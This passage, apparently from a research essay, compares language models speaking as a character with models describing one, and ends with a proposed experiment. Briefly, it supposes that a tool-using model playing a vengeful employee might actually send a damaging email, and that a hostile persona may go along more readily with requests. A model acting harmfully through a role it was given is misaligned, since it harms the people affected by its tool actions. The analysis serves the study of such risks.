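A role also tends to persist after the answer, because the earlier conversation shapes how the model continues. A hostile character may therefore influence later replies, and may also be more inclined to go along with whoever is addressing it. A description of the character need not affect later replies. The difference is greater if the model can use tools. A model playing a vengeful employee might send the damaging email, while a model asked what the employee would do only has to describe it.

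The strongest objection is that the harm often lies in the content. Dangerous instructions are equally usable whether the assistant reports them or a character recites them, and a quoted insult can still hurt. Xu and colleagues therefore counted a reply as harmful even if it only repeated harmful language from the prompt.

Their examples also show that cleaning up a report can stop it from making sense. One phrase described someone calling a presidential nominee a series of insulting names and broke off before the last one. After considering its readers, GPT-3.5 completed the list with "individual" in one version and "public figure" in the other. The result was more polite but made no sense as an account of an insult. A journalist or historian may need the actual words, with a clear statement of who used them.

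Attributing a view to a group can make a false generalisation more convincing than expressing it as a character. If a simulated Russian says that women's rights are unimportant, a reader may take this as the view of one invented character, whereas "Russians consider women's rights unimportant" sounds like a finding about a country. Durmus and colleagues' model made claims of this kind when predicting Russian answers, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the models exaggerated group differences far more when predicting than when answering as members.

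Some uses also require the model to speak as a character. A trainee doctor practising how to break bad news needs a patient who reacts, and a summary of how patients tend to react is a poor substitute. Here it is better to make the role safer than to replace it with a description. For example, the system can tell the user clearly that a model is playing the patient, and the model can return to speaking as the assistant when the exercise ends.

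Whether a model speaks as a character or describes one should therefore matter most when people might take the character's words as sincere, become attached to the character, or give it the power to act, and least when the information itself is dangerous. These predictions come from the arguments, and an experiment could test them. It would give a model the same character, subject and facts each time, and ask it either to speak as the character or to describe what the character would say. Judges could rate how harmful the content is without seeing attributions such as "he would say", while other readers, shown the full answers, report whether they think the assistant agrees with the content. A neutral question at the end would show whether the role had affected the model's later answers.
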